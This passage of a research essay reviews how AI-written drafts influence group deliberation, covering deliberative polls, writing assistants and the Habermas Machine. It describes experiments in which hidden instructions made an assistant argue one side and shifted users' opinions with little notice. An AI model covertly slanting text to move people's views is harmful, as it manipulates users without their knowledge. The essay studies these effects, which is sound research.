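A draft that contains no number can still influence people through the considerations it puts first. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested in an experiment whether conversation weakens the effect of frames from political elites. Conversations that included conflicting perspectives eliminated the framing effect, but those that included only common perspectives did not change it.

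Discussion alone does not protect a group from a draft's framing. Suppose a draft presents parks entirely as a matter of children's health. Five people who all think about parks that way can talk for an hour without anyone mentioning flooding or the cost of upkeep. A member who came to the meeting worried about flooding can raise the issue with the others.

An AI-mediated group falls between these cases. Its members all read the same draft, so they share a frame, but they may have disagreed before they read it. The effect Druckman and Nelson found also depends on members talking to each other. With the Habermas Machine's private critiques, one member's objection reaches the others only if the model includes it in the revision. If both the draft and the revision leave out flooding, the other members may never learn that anyone raised it.

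Disagreement protected people's opinions in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, whereas in Tu and Goel's model it preserves the text, with divided groups keeping the first draft longest. These results seem to point in opposite directions, but they concern different things. A divided panel might therefore stop seeing the issue the way the draft presents it and still leave most of the wording alone. Detecting both effects would require measuring private opinions as well as the final text.

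### How deliberative polls work

Deliberative Polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, provides much of the evidence on how structured discussion affects opinion when nobody writes a draft. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and survey their views with a questionnaire. They send everyone balanced briefing materials and usually bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issues in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators and put questions to panels of experts who disagree. At the end, they privately fill in the same questionnaire again.

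The organizers do not ask for a verdict or a joint statement, and they discourage votes and shows of hands along the way. The poll's result is the participants' private answers before and after the discussion. There is no draft to bias the result, although participants all read the same briefing.

Researchers who helped develop the method pooled 21 of these polls, most from the United States and Britain, to see whether discussion distorts opinion. The data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, or 2,601 group-issue pairs. The researchers placed attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three changes that social pressure would be expected to produce, which they call homogenization, polarization and domination. Homogenization is convergence within a group, measured as a fall in the standard deviation of members' attitudes. Polarization is a shift in the group's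 average toward whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start. Domination is a shift in the average toward the initial view of the group's male, better-educated or richer members.

| Change in the group | Average size | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

A negative number means the opposite happened on average. The figures for domination vary with the kind of advantage. Groups converged more often than not, but only by a small amount. In a group whose standard deviation started at 0.245, a fall of 0.013 would be about 5 percent. Groups moderated slightly more often than they polarized, and they showed no regular tendency to follow their advantaged members.

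This was true even though people changed their opinions. Individual answers moved by 0.203 on average, about a fifth of the scale, and the average for a whole sample moved by 0.092. The researchers conclude that participants were mostly weighing arguments. They reason that social pressure should make all three patterns clearly more common than their opposites, while weighing arguments should produce each pattern about half the time.

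In predicting one half, the researchers assume that outside forces driving opinions apart, such as one-sided media, are about as strong as those keeping them lukewarm, such as inattention. Survey noise could also produce part of the pattern. People who answer a questionnaire twice often give somewhat different answers even without deliberating, which adds to individual change without pushing groups in any consistent direction. The case for deliberation is therefore weaker than the case against regular, strong convergence, which the data support directly.

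Averages can also hide changes within a group. *Beyond Polarization (2026)* links opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. This can reorganize opinions in complex ways that standard measures of polarization may miss. For example, if two members swap positions, the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

A larger gap, for the question of machine-written drafts, is that the convergence measure only compares members of the same group. Suppose ten groups begin with averages spread from 0.3 to 0.7, and after reading the same briefing and hearing the same experts they all end at 0.5. If the members of each group remain as far apart as before, the measure is zero for all ten, even though the groups' averages are now identical. The polarization measure would show moderation, but it would also show moderation if all the groups started on one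 side and moved toward the middle together, keeping their distance from each other. Deliberative polls therefore offer some reassurance about convergence inside groups, but very little about whether a shared text makes separate groups more alike.

### Changing the order of topics

The pooled polls also lack a comparison with people who did not deliberate. In *Disaggregating deliberations effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues created one inside a poll near New Haven, Connecticut. Participants considered two local issues, expanding an airport and sharing property tax revenue between towns. The researchers randomly chose which issue each small group discussed first and surveyed everyone after the first session. At that point, each participant had discussed only one issue, so the groups that had started with different issues served as controls for each other.

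*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, describes the poll, which had 133 participants from an interview sample of 1,032. In the year before the poll, the region's most popular daily newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. People who had discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions on it dramatically. Those who had not yet discussed it showed no change, although they too had received the invitation and briefing materials and had talked casually with other participants. Discussion had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport.

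The comparison shows the effect of discussing a topic. It doesn't show the effect of order, which would require testing whether the first topic discussed affected how people later judged the other one. The experiment also didn't vary the briefing, so it can't show how a slanted text would have changed opinions. It does suggest that reading a balanced text was not enough to change people's opinions on an unfamiliar issue, while a session of discussion and expert questioning was. A draft that proposes one position may well affect people differently from a briefing that lays out several.

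J-PAL notes that other deliberative polls have also found larger changes on less prominent issues. This fits the idea that prior opinions act as competing anchors, though people may just have had more to learn about revenue sharing.

Deliberation in New Haven also made participants' rankings of the options more likely to be "single-peaked", which bears on a drafter's power. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. For example, someone who ranks a large airport expansion first, a small one second and none third fits this pattern, but someone who ranks the large expansion first and no expansion second does not.

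When rankings don't have this structure, majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the winner. If discussion before any drafting makes such cycles less likely, it could reduce the agenda setter's power. The New Haven poll didn't test this, because its participants never had to vote on anything together.

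### From private answers to a shared text

Joint drafting brings back pressures that deliberative polls try to remove. The pooled analysis argues that members of a group told to reach consensus converge partly because of that instruction, and that public votes and shows of hands are likely to push people toward agreement. A draft that sets out the group's common ground may work like an early show of hands, since it gives each member an impression of where the others stand. That impression may be wrong if the draft favors one side. Members of a Habermas Machine group give their ratings privately, as poll participants do, but by then they have already read the statements.

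A fair baseline for the draft's effect on convergence in an AI-mediated group would be a group with the same task and the same opinions, but with either no draft or a counterfactual one. Deliberative polls differ from AI-mediated groups in their goal, and often in recruitment, expert panels and the length of discussion. The pooled polls show little convergence, but they don't show which of these features limits it. If an AI-mediated group converges more, the draft may therefore not be the cause.

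The laboratory figures are also hard to turn into a forecast for drafts. The indexes in these experiments range from 0.13 for the students in Padua to 0.52 for Meub and Proeger's individuals, and they concern judgments that people could give as a single number. A draft combines a position with reasons, wording and omissions. Its reasons might make it more persuasive than a bare number, but members' existing opinions might make it less so.

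## Experiments with individuals who write with AI

Researchers can use language models that help people write to test how prose, rather than numbers, influences people. Participants in these experiments work alone, so nobody responds to their text or votes on it. But two of the effects could also occur with a group's first draft. A slanted assistant might change what its users believe, and a shared assistant might make different people's texts more alike.

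### An assistant with a built-in slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. For one group of writers, hidden instructions made the assistant suggest text arguing that social media is good for society, and for another group, text arguing that it is bad. The researchers had to keep repeating the instruction, because otherwise the suggestions followed the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the other side.

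Hired judges then labeled the opinion in each sentence. Compared with unaided writers, those with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average text by about 0.29 in its own direction, so the two groups' texts were 0.58 apart. The suggestions could differ by at most 2 points on this scale, so the anchoring index for the text is at least 0.29. Some of this shift is copying, because the texts include suggestions that writers accepted.

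Each assistant also shifted the opinions writers reported in a survey after the task, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with half a standard deviation for the text they wrote. In that survey, 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers. If groups respond similarly, the statement they endorse could overstate how far their members have changed their minds.

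Haste explains only part of the effect. People who spent four to six minutes writing still produced text that leaned toward their assistant's side, though less than people who finished quickly. Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before they wrote, because stating an opinion might have committed them to it. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned. The figures for writers who agreed or disagreed with the assistant are less reliable, because they depend on participants' memories of their earlier opinions, and the assistant had shifted those memories too.

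### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They reanalyzed 1,291 of these writing sessions and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying what each had just written with a similar assistant. Interviewees said they interrupted their own thinking to decide whether they agreed with a suggested sentence, and they often accepted sentences they merely didn't object to. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". So an assistant can shift a text just by suggesting some true points and not others, which is closer to framing than to anchoring.

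In the logged sessions, writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when Bhat and colleagues counted only words people typed themselves. Part of this association probably comes from the text influencing the suggestions, since an assistant that continues a text about bullying will suggest more about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. Each assisted group also covered a narrower range of topics than the unaided writers.

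### Warnings and newer models

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published the main follow-up in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote in two experiments. Those who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward the assistant's position. Jakesch and colleagues had proposed that people might infer their opinions from what they had just written, but if reading the suggestions was enough, copying them can't fully explain the shift.

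Neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterward reduced the shift. Warnings worked better in the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people classified items with the help of a faulty AI. Those who had read a warning were less likely to adopt the AI's systematic error, though in one experiment the warning helped only once people were working without the AI. A wary person can look for the right answer to a classification, but a slanted suggestion about the death penalty may contain no error to find.

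Organizers of a citizens' panel are unlikely to tell their AI mediator to argue for one side, so experiments with models that aren't given such instructions are more relevant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom for their views on political proposals. Participants gave each view as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then used one of these to write a new paragraph, which the participant could edit. This task closely resembles an AI mediator's, but with one person instead of a group.

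Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred them to their own 63 percent of the time. Yet readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI was involved. They also saw the writers as more alike on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident they seemed. On average, the AI changed readers' impressions by 10.5 points when given only the writer's numerical rating, but by 5 or 6 points when given the writer's full paragraph. This smaller change is a reason to collect full paragraphs before drafting, as the Habermas Machine does.

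Röttger and colleagues then tried to reduce the exaggeration. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't get them to edit more or to like the AI's text less. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect either. They also generated several paragraphs and chose the one that a separate model, trained on readers' ratings, predicted would distort the stance least. This cut the exaggeration by 55 percent, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent. A mediator that picks drafts by predicted endorsement may therefore pass over the most faithful one.

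This study measured how the writers' opinions looked to others. It didn't test whether the writers themselves changed their minds.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a shift toward neutrality instead. They asked 100 people whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among people who had the model generate much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 69 percent higher than among people without access. The heavy users chose to be heavy users, however, and people without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let the model write. (The researchers also found that models asked only to correct grammar sometimes changed an essay's conclusion.)

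The two findings may be compatible. Röttger and colleagues' participants had to state a position before the model wrote anything, while people in the other experiment could turn to the model before they had one. Perhaps models sharpen clear opinions and write something neutral when the person has no opinion. If so, the same mediator could exaggerate the division in one panel and hide it in another, depending on what members wrote first.

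### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment on homogenization, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some story writers plot ideas from GPT-4. Raters found these writers' stories more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Similarity rose by 10.7 percent among writers with access to one idea and by 8.9 percent among writers with access to five, according to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025).

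These figures come from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, $a$ and $b$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lists' vector lengths. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have many more numbers, 1,536 in the model that Wan and Kalman used. A group's similarity is the average over all pairs of its texts, and homogenization appears as a higher average among people who used AI.

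The similarity scale runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones, but texts on the same subject have scores close together near the top. Wan and Kalman ran Doshi and Hauser's prompt 30 times, and the plots' average similarity was 0.91. They also created different AI personas to vary the ideas. Plots from these personas still averaged 0.83, although the final stories were as diverse as those written without AI. A difference of a few hundredths can therefore separate plots that are plainly alike from plots that aren't.

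It also makes percentages hard to interpret. If unaided stories had a similarity of about 0.83, a rise of 10.7 percent would bring the score to 0.92, which is higher than the similarity among 30 plots that one model wrote from one prompt. That would be surprising for stories by different people, so the percentages are probably relative to something narrower than the raw score. If so, the raw difference is much smaller than the percentage suggests.

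Standardized figures avoid this problem by comparing the difference with the usual spread. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations when people worked with AI, or by 0.66 when one outlying study was excluded. That is a large effect, but it is based on only six comparisons. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that research on collective diversity has covered too few models, tasks and populations.

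### Paying people to be different

Participants in an online experiment have little reason to care whether their story resembles a stranger's, so Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, paid some of them for originality. In one study 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 people wrote product pitches for a digital camera. Half of each sample could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. Half of each sample competed for bonuses that went only to the most original texts, while the other half earned a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

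Most people with access to the AI asked it for at least one complete draft (91 percent in the first study and 83 percent in the second). Many of the drafted stories opened with the narrator waking up, and by the embedding measures the first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to each other than the texts people finally submitted. Editing and further prompting therefore recovered much of the lost diversity, but the final texts of AI users were still significantly more similar to each other than those of unaided writers in 19 of 28 tests.

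The short stories show why researchers need more than one measure. By submission, AI users' stories no longer differed much from unaided ones in variety of wording, but their embeddings were still more alike, perhaps because of similar plots and style. By contrast, Burtch found that computer code converged in its text but not in its approaches.

Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted pitches more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. The stories also became more diverse, but not significantly. In both studies, AI users' writing remained less diverse than that of people who wrote alone. People rewarded for originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. In the pitches, the median share of text traceable to the AI was 67 percent for people rewarded for originality and 87 percent for those rewarded for quality. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text,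 so familiarity with AI may not keep a group from relying on a draft.

Unlike Jo and Raghavan's writers, members of a civic panel succeed when others endorse their statement, and they get no bonus for reaching a different conclusion from another panel. The writers could also rewrite every sentence, whereas members of a Habermas Machine group write critiques and the model does the rewriting. The recovery from first draft to final text was therefore probably larger in the experiment than it would be in a mediated group.

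### Letting an agent choose

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people let AI agents make the whole decision for them. They separate distinctiveness (how unusual a person's choices are compared with everyone else's) from diversity (how widely one person's choices range). The study used generic agents, which had no information about the person, and personalized agents, which had a profile of the person.

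In the first study, GPT-4o acted as a generic agent and as a personalized agent, choosing between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. Both agents favored popular pages compared with random selection, and the generic agent did so more strongly. The personalized agent narrowed the range of topics more than the generic one did. All the effects were small, at most about 0.3 standard deviations.

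The second study used a better baseline, the choices of 348 people who each picked 10 to 15 items from catalogs of 150 films, books and podcasts. GPT-5 mini then chose for them from the same catalogs, as either a generic or a personalized agent. The generic agent's picks differed much less from person to person than people's own picks did, by 2.2 standard deviations, but each person's set was somewhat more varied. The personalized agent's picks differed more from person to person than people's own, by 0.74 standard deviations, and each person's set was slightly less varied on one of two measures.

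Matz and colleagues also varied the order in which people saw the catalogs. People's own choices were almost equally distinctive and diverse whether ChatGPT had sorted the items or they appeared in random order. This fits Burtch's argument that delegation causes convergence, though a list of films, unlike a draft, doesn't contain arguments that could persuade people.

An AI mediator that predicts how members will rank its drafts works partly like a personalized agent. It might represent a member's usual politics well but miss the one issue on which that member disagrees with them. Someone who opposes most public spending but wants a park to serve as a flood basin could get a draft suited to a typical opponent of spending. This is a guess, because nobody in these studies was choosing between political statements. It could be tested by checking how well the drafts cover the views of members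 with unusual combinations of opinions.

### From one writer to a group

Members of a panel may use an assistant to write the opinions that the mediator will read. The assistant's influence would then begin before the first draft, and the opinions would no longer reliably show what the members thought. If they all used the same assistant, the mediator might find common ground that came from the assistant.

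Discussion could correct this if members bring conflicting perspectives, as in Druckman and Nelson's experiment. But the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study covered fewer topics when they shared a slanted assistant, so a panel whose members shared one might have few conflicting perspectives left.

Discussion could also spread the slant. A panel member who has shown a paragraph to others may feel bound to stand by it, whereas the solitary writers never had to defend their text. The paragraph can also sway the people who read it. In another study by Röttger and colleagues, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was twice as large where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where it had changed little.

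The evidence on homogenization is harder to apply to deliberating groups, because two groups can write similar statements and want different things. "The city should pay for the new park" and "The city should not pay for the new park" share nearly all their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together. It could also place statements from two panels that both want the park far apart if one writes about flooding and the other about children. A study of group statements would need judges to label the position each statement takes, as Jakesch and colleagues' judges did for single sentences, and would need to report agreement on positions separately from similarity of text.

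## Experiments in which a model writes the group's statement

The Habermas Machine experiments tested a language model's text on groups instead of solitary writers. Tessler and colleagues published the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, in *Science* in October 2024.

The Habermas Machine grew out of a system that Bakker and colleagues described in 2022 in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. That system also wrote candidate statements and predicted how much each member would agree with them. It then combined the predicted scores using formulas called social welfare functions. According to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, these ranged from a utilitarian one, which weighs everyone's score equally, to a "Rawlsian" one, which considers only the most dissenting member. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead. Scores are useful only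 if one person's 6 means the same as another's, and members might gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement.

### How the machine predicts a vote

The researchers trained the system on data from 2,110 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online research platform. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, titled *Habermas Machine*, gives the details. Participants ranked four candidate statements at a time, and the researchers fitted a "reward model" to their choices. This model reads the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and gives the candidate a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the probability that the member prefers candidate A to candidate B:

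$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that this member ranks A higher. The researchers trained the component that writes the statements on those of its own attempts that participants gave an average quality rating above 5 out of 7.

Participants gave these rankings and ratings after reading the statements, so the training rewarded whatever made people like a statement, whether the statement described their views accurately or changed them.

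For each group, the machine ranks the candidates by each member's predicted scores, then runs a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that would beat every other one by majority vote wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory. The researchers chose this method partly because a candidate gains nothing from having near-copies in the pool, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. They also used it to count members' actual rankings.

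Other voting rules could produce different winners from the same predictions. In this hypothetical example, the model predicts how five members would rate three drafts on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Draft | Predicted ratings | Mean | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 2, 1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

The Schulze method picks draft A, because three of the five members prefer it to either alternative. The utilitarian formula picks B, which has the highest mean, and the Rawlsian formula picks C, which is best for the least satisfied member.

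Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election was most responsible for the high endorsement. They also found that their small reward model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that they had not trained for the task. That comparison is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

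### Preference for the machine's text

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at 56 percent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned using AI can help groups find common ground*. The human mediators were not professionals. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* describes how the researchers formed groups of six and randomly picked one member to write the group's statement.

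The comparison also gave the machine an advantage that has little to do with writing skill. The machine wrote many statements and submitted the one it predicted members would like best, while the person submitted just one. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 32 is on average about two standard deviations better than a typical one. The machine would gain less than that because its predictions are imperfect. A person who could test several versions on colleagues would also gain something.

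A first attempt by an untrained person is also a weak stand-in for human mediation, because mediators who follow Fisher's single-text method revise their drafts repeatedly. The machine benefited from revision too. Group members approved of its revised statements more than its initial ones, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort members had put in by then.

### Changes in agreement

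Members stated their position on the question before and after the procedure. Mediated groups were less divided afterward, while groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. In a 2025 talk described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said that opinions had shifted by small but significant amounts and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

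According to the *Habermas Machine* explainer, human mediators increased agreement about as much as the machine did. If so, having a shared statement to respond to may matter more than whether a model wrote it. But group members in the direct comparison saw both the mediator's statement and the machine's, so either could have changed their minds.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the country's demographics, and report "convergent shifts in position across groups on certain topics". This part of the study is the most relevant to homogenization because, at five people to a group, about 40 groups would have used the same mediator.

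Groups can move in the same direction without becoming more alike. The shift might come from a lean in the model's drafts, or from arguments that people across the country find convincing once they hear them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give some of the assembly's groups a different drafter.

### Whose position the statement reflects

The researchers checked the statements for bias by using embeddings to place opinions and statements on a line between "yes" and "no" answers to the question. They divided each group by its members' initial positions and treated the smaller side as the minority. Statements usually fell between the opinions they were based on.

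In simplified form, the weight a statement gives the minority is

$$w = \frac{\text{majority's average position} - \text{statement's position}}{\text{majority's average position} - \text{minority's average position}}$$

Suppose four members average 0.8 on this line and the fifth is at 0.2. A statement at 0.68 gives the fifth member a weight of 0.12/0.6, or 0.2, which is one member's proportional share in a group of five. A statement at 0.56 gives that member a weight of 0.4, twice that share.

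Tessler and colleagues report that the initial statements weighted the majority and minority in proportion to their size, and that the revised statements tended to give the minority more weight than its share of the group, probably because dissenters had more to criticize in the initial winning statement. This is evidence against the concern that a first draft prevents the minority from influencing the final statement, because the critiques moved the text, on average, toward the people it suited least.

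The measure $w$ doesn't show whether a statement covers members' different reasons for their positions. A member who shares the majority's position for an unusual reason counts as part of the majority, so a statement can omit that reason without changing $w$. The measure also doesn't show where a statement's content came from.

The *Habermas Machine* explainer describes a session from the study's supplement in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the participants had suggested. The revised candidate statements changed only minor details. By the end, four of the five opposed fining people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped contributing by the critique stage.

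This was only one session, and it was unusual because the researchers were comparing four ways of generating statements. But it shows that a mediator can introduce its own proposal as well as select among the members' views. Tessler and colleagues consider this potentially useful, and write that common ground often involves new syntheses. A human mediator might have suggested the same compromise, and the group may have welcomed it. Still, if placed on the yes-or-no line, the statement would look like an ordinary compromise between the members' positions, although its main proposal came from the model.

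### Where anchoring could enter

The procedure partly protects against anchoring, because members write their opinions before they see a draft and rate the statements privately. But a language model writes every option they rank, their critiques respond to the winning text, and there is only one round of revision. In Tu and Goel's model, if $\lambda$ is 0.6, one revision leaves on average between 60 and 80 percent of the gap between two opposite drafts. That model assumes members edit the text themselves, so the figure for a group that only comments could be higher or lower.

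As one check on the draft's influence, the researchers tested whether bias in the statements was related to changes in participants' beliefs and found no statistical relationship. This is some evidence against strong steering. However, the researchers did not assign the bias at random, and if most statements were nearly balanced, there was little bias that could have changed beliefs. A mediator that consistently favored one side could have a larger effect.

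Participants also said that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, and that most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome. These reports suggest that taking part was a good experience, but they are weak evidence about whether the model influenced participants, because few of the writers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment noticed that their assistant was slanted.

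Scaling up could give the machine more opportunities to influence the result. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. It would write 111 winning statements in all, not counting revisions, and from the second level on it would work from its own earlier statements. If it pushed each statement three points in the same direction and nothing corrected this, the final text would be off by nine points. But residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where a view had disappeared.

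### Anchoring, learning and persuasion

Suppose a member wants to give parks 30 percent of a fund, reads a draft proposing 40 percent, and afterward favors 36. The member may have anchored on the 40 percent figure, learned from the draft that the others want more for parks and decided to meet them partway, or been persuaded by a good argument in the draft about flooding. Agreement increases by the same amount in each case, but most people would worry about the anchoring, accept the compromise and welcome the persuasion.

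The groups that only read each other's opinions didn't converge, so raw information about other people's views was apparently not enough. But people may learn more from a good summary than from several separate paragraphs, because it shows how the views fit together. The mediated groups also criticized a shared text, which the other groups didn't have. Learning therefore remains a possible explanation for the mediated groups' convergence, along with anchoring and persuasion.

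Comparing alternative drafts would help to separate them, for example drafts that make the same arguments but give a different figure. The machine's discarded candidates could supply some of these drafts, since it wrote them from the same opinions.

### Objections to the design

Critics of the study have mostly asked whether its procedure deserves the trust that participants gave it. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research lab MINT, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a May 2025 letter to *Science* that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their point that different voting procedures can turn the same inputs into very different collective choices. In the hypothetical example above, members who saw draft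 A win might take it for the group's view, unaware that another reasonable rule would have chosen B or C.

If people see the machine as objective, its drafts could have more influence than a colleague's. In *Computation and Deliberation*, on the Communications of the ACM's blog, Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that people who believe AI statements are inherently neutral may be less likely to engage critically with them. Sætra calls for research into whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from a machine. Researchers could give comparable groups the same draft, labelled as written by a machine or by a person, and measure how much members change it and how much they like it.

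Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the design embodies a narrow idea of democracy. Participants only write twice and evaluate twice, and they never have to answer one another's arguments. On this view, the system takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, whereas deliberation should give people room to reconsider what they want. The finding that participants often changed their minds weakens this objection somewhat, but they did so in response to a statement, not in an exchange with the people who disagreed.

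Palomo Hernández also criticizes the questions. One of the examples the designers used to generate them asked whether it would be a good idea to "further" increase taxes on corporations, which could suggest that those taxes had already risen a lot. This framing precedes any draft, so even a perfectly faithful drafter would inherit it. But Palomo Hernández acknowledges that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine, and a group could choose its own.

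Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with a machine that generates consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the argument as saying that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, but saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse. Palomo Hernández explains this precondition as an openness to reaching agreement. The designers named the system after Habermas without asking him. He told a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025).

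The dispute about how to read Habermas matters in practice because the goal affects what the draft contains. Suppose three members want a new park, two oppose it, and all five want the existing park repaired. A statement about repairs would probably win the most endorsement. But the members might think a fair account of their views should begin with the disagreement over the new park. A system that selects for endorsement is unlikely to show them that version.

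In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues answer some of these objections. They write that common ground can include a statement of what the group disagrees about, and that the machine's outputs are non-binding proposals that people can approve or reject. The experiments didn't fully allow this, since members could not vote to reject both final statements.

The paper separates fairness into three tasks. The candidate statements should reflect the range of views in the group. The predicted rankings should be equally accurate for everyone, though this may be difficult to achieve for people who write in nonstandard English. The voting rule should match the group's idea of fairness, and organizers could choose one that gives minorities more weight. The paper also suggests showing members the machine's predictions so that members can correct them.

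These would be improvements, and making the voting rule visible would address part of Cohen and Kugelberg's concern. But correcting a prediction only re-ranks the existing candidates, so it doesn't help a member whose preferred statement the model never wrote. The first of the three tasks therefore matters most for the draft's influence, and it is also the only one for which the 2024 system had no special mechanism.

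Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it, only more and less reasonable representations of it. They would use these systems to help groups understand themselves, but warn against letting the systems make binding decisions. If they are right about collective will, two quite different drafts could both be faithful to the same opinions. Showing that a draft is fair would then not show that it had little influence, because another fair draft might have led the group to endorse a different statement.

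### Distrust of deliberation run by AI

The participants in these experiments had all agreed to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of how the general public reacts to the use of AI in deliberation. In February 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and answered questions about the quality of such a process.

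When AI performed the task, interest was 0.30 points lower and expected quality 0.29 points lower. These differences are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, but precisely estimated. In an exploratory comparison of the tasks, people were especially reluctant to have AI summarize content, highlight or structure arguments, or aggregate opinions, which is most of what an AI mediator does. They rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking.

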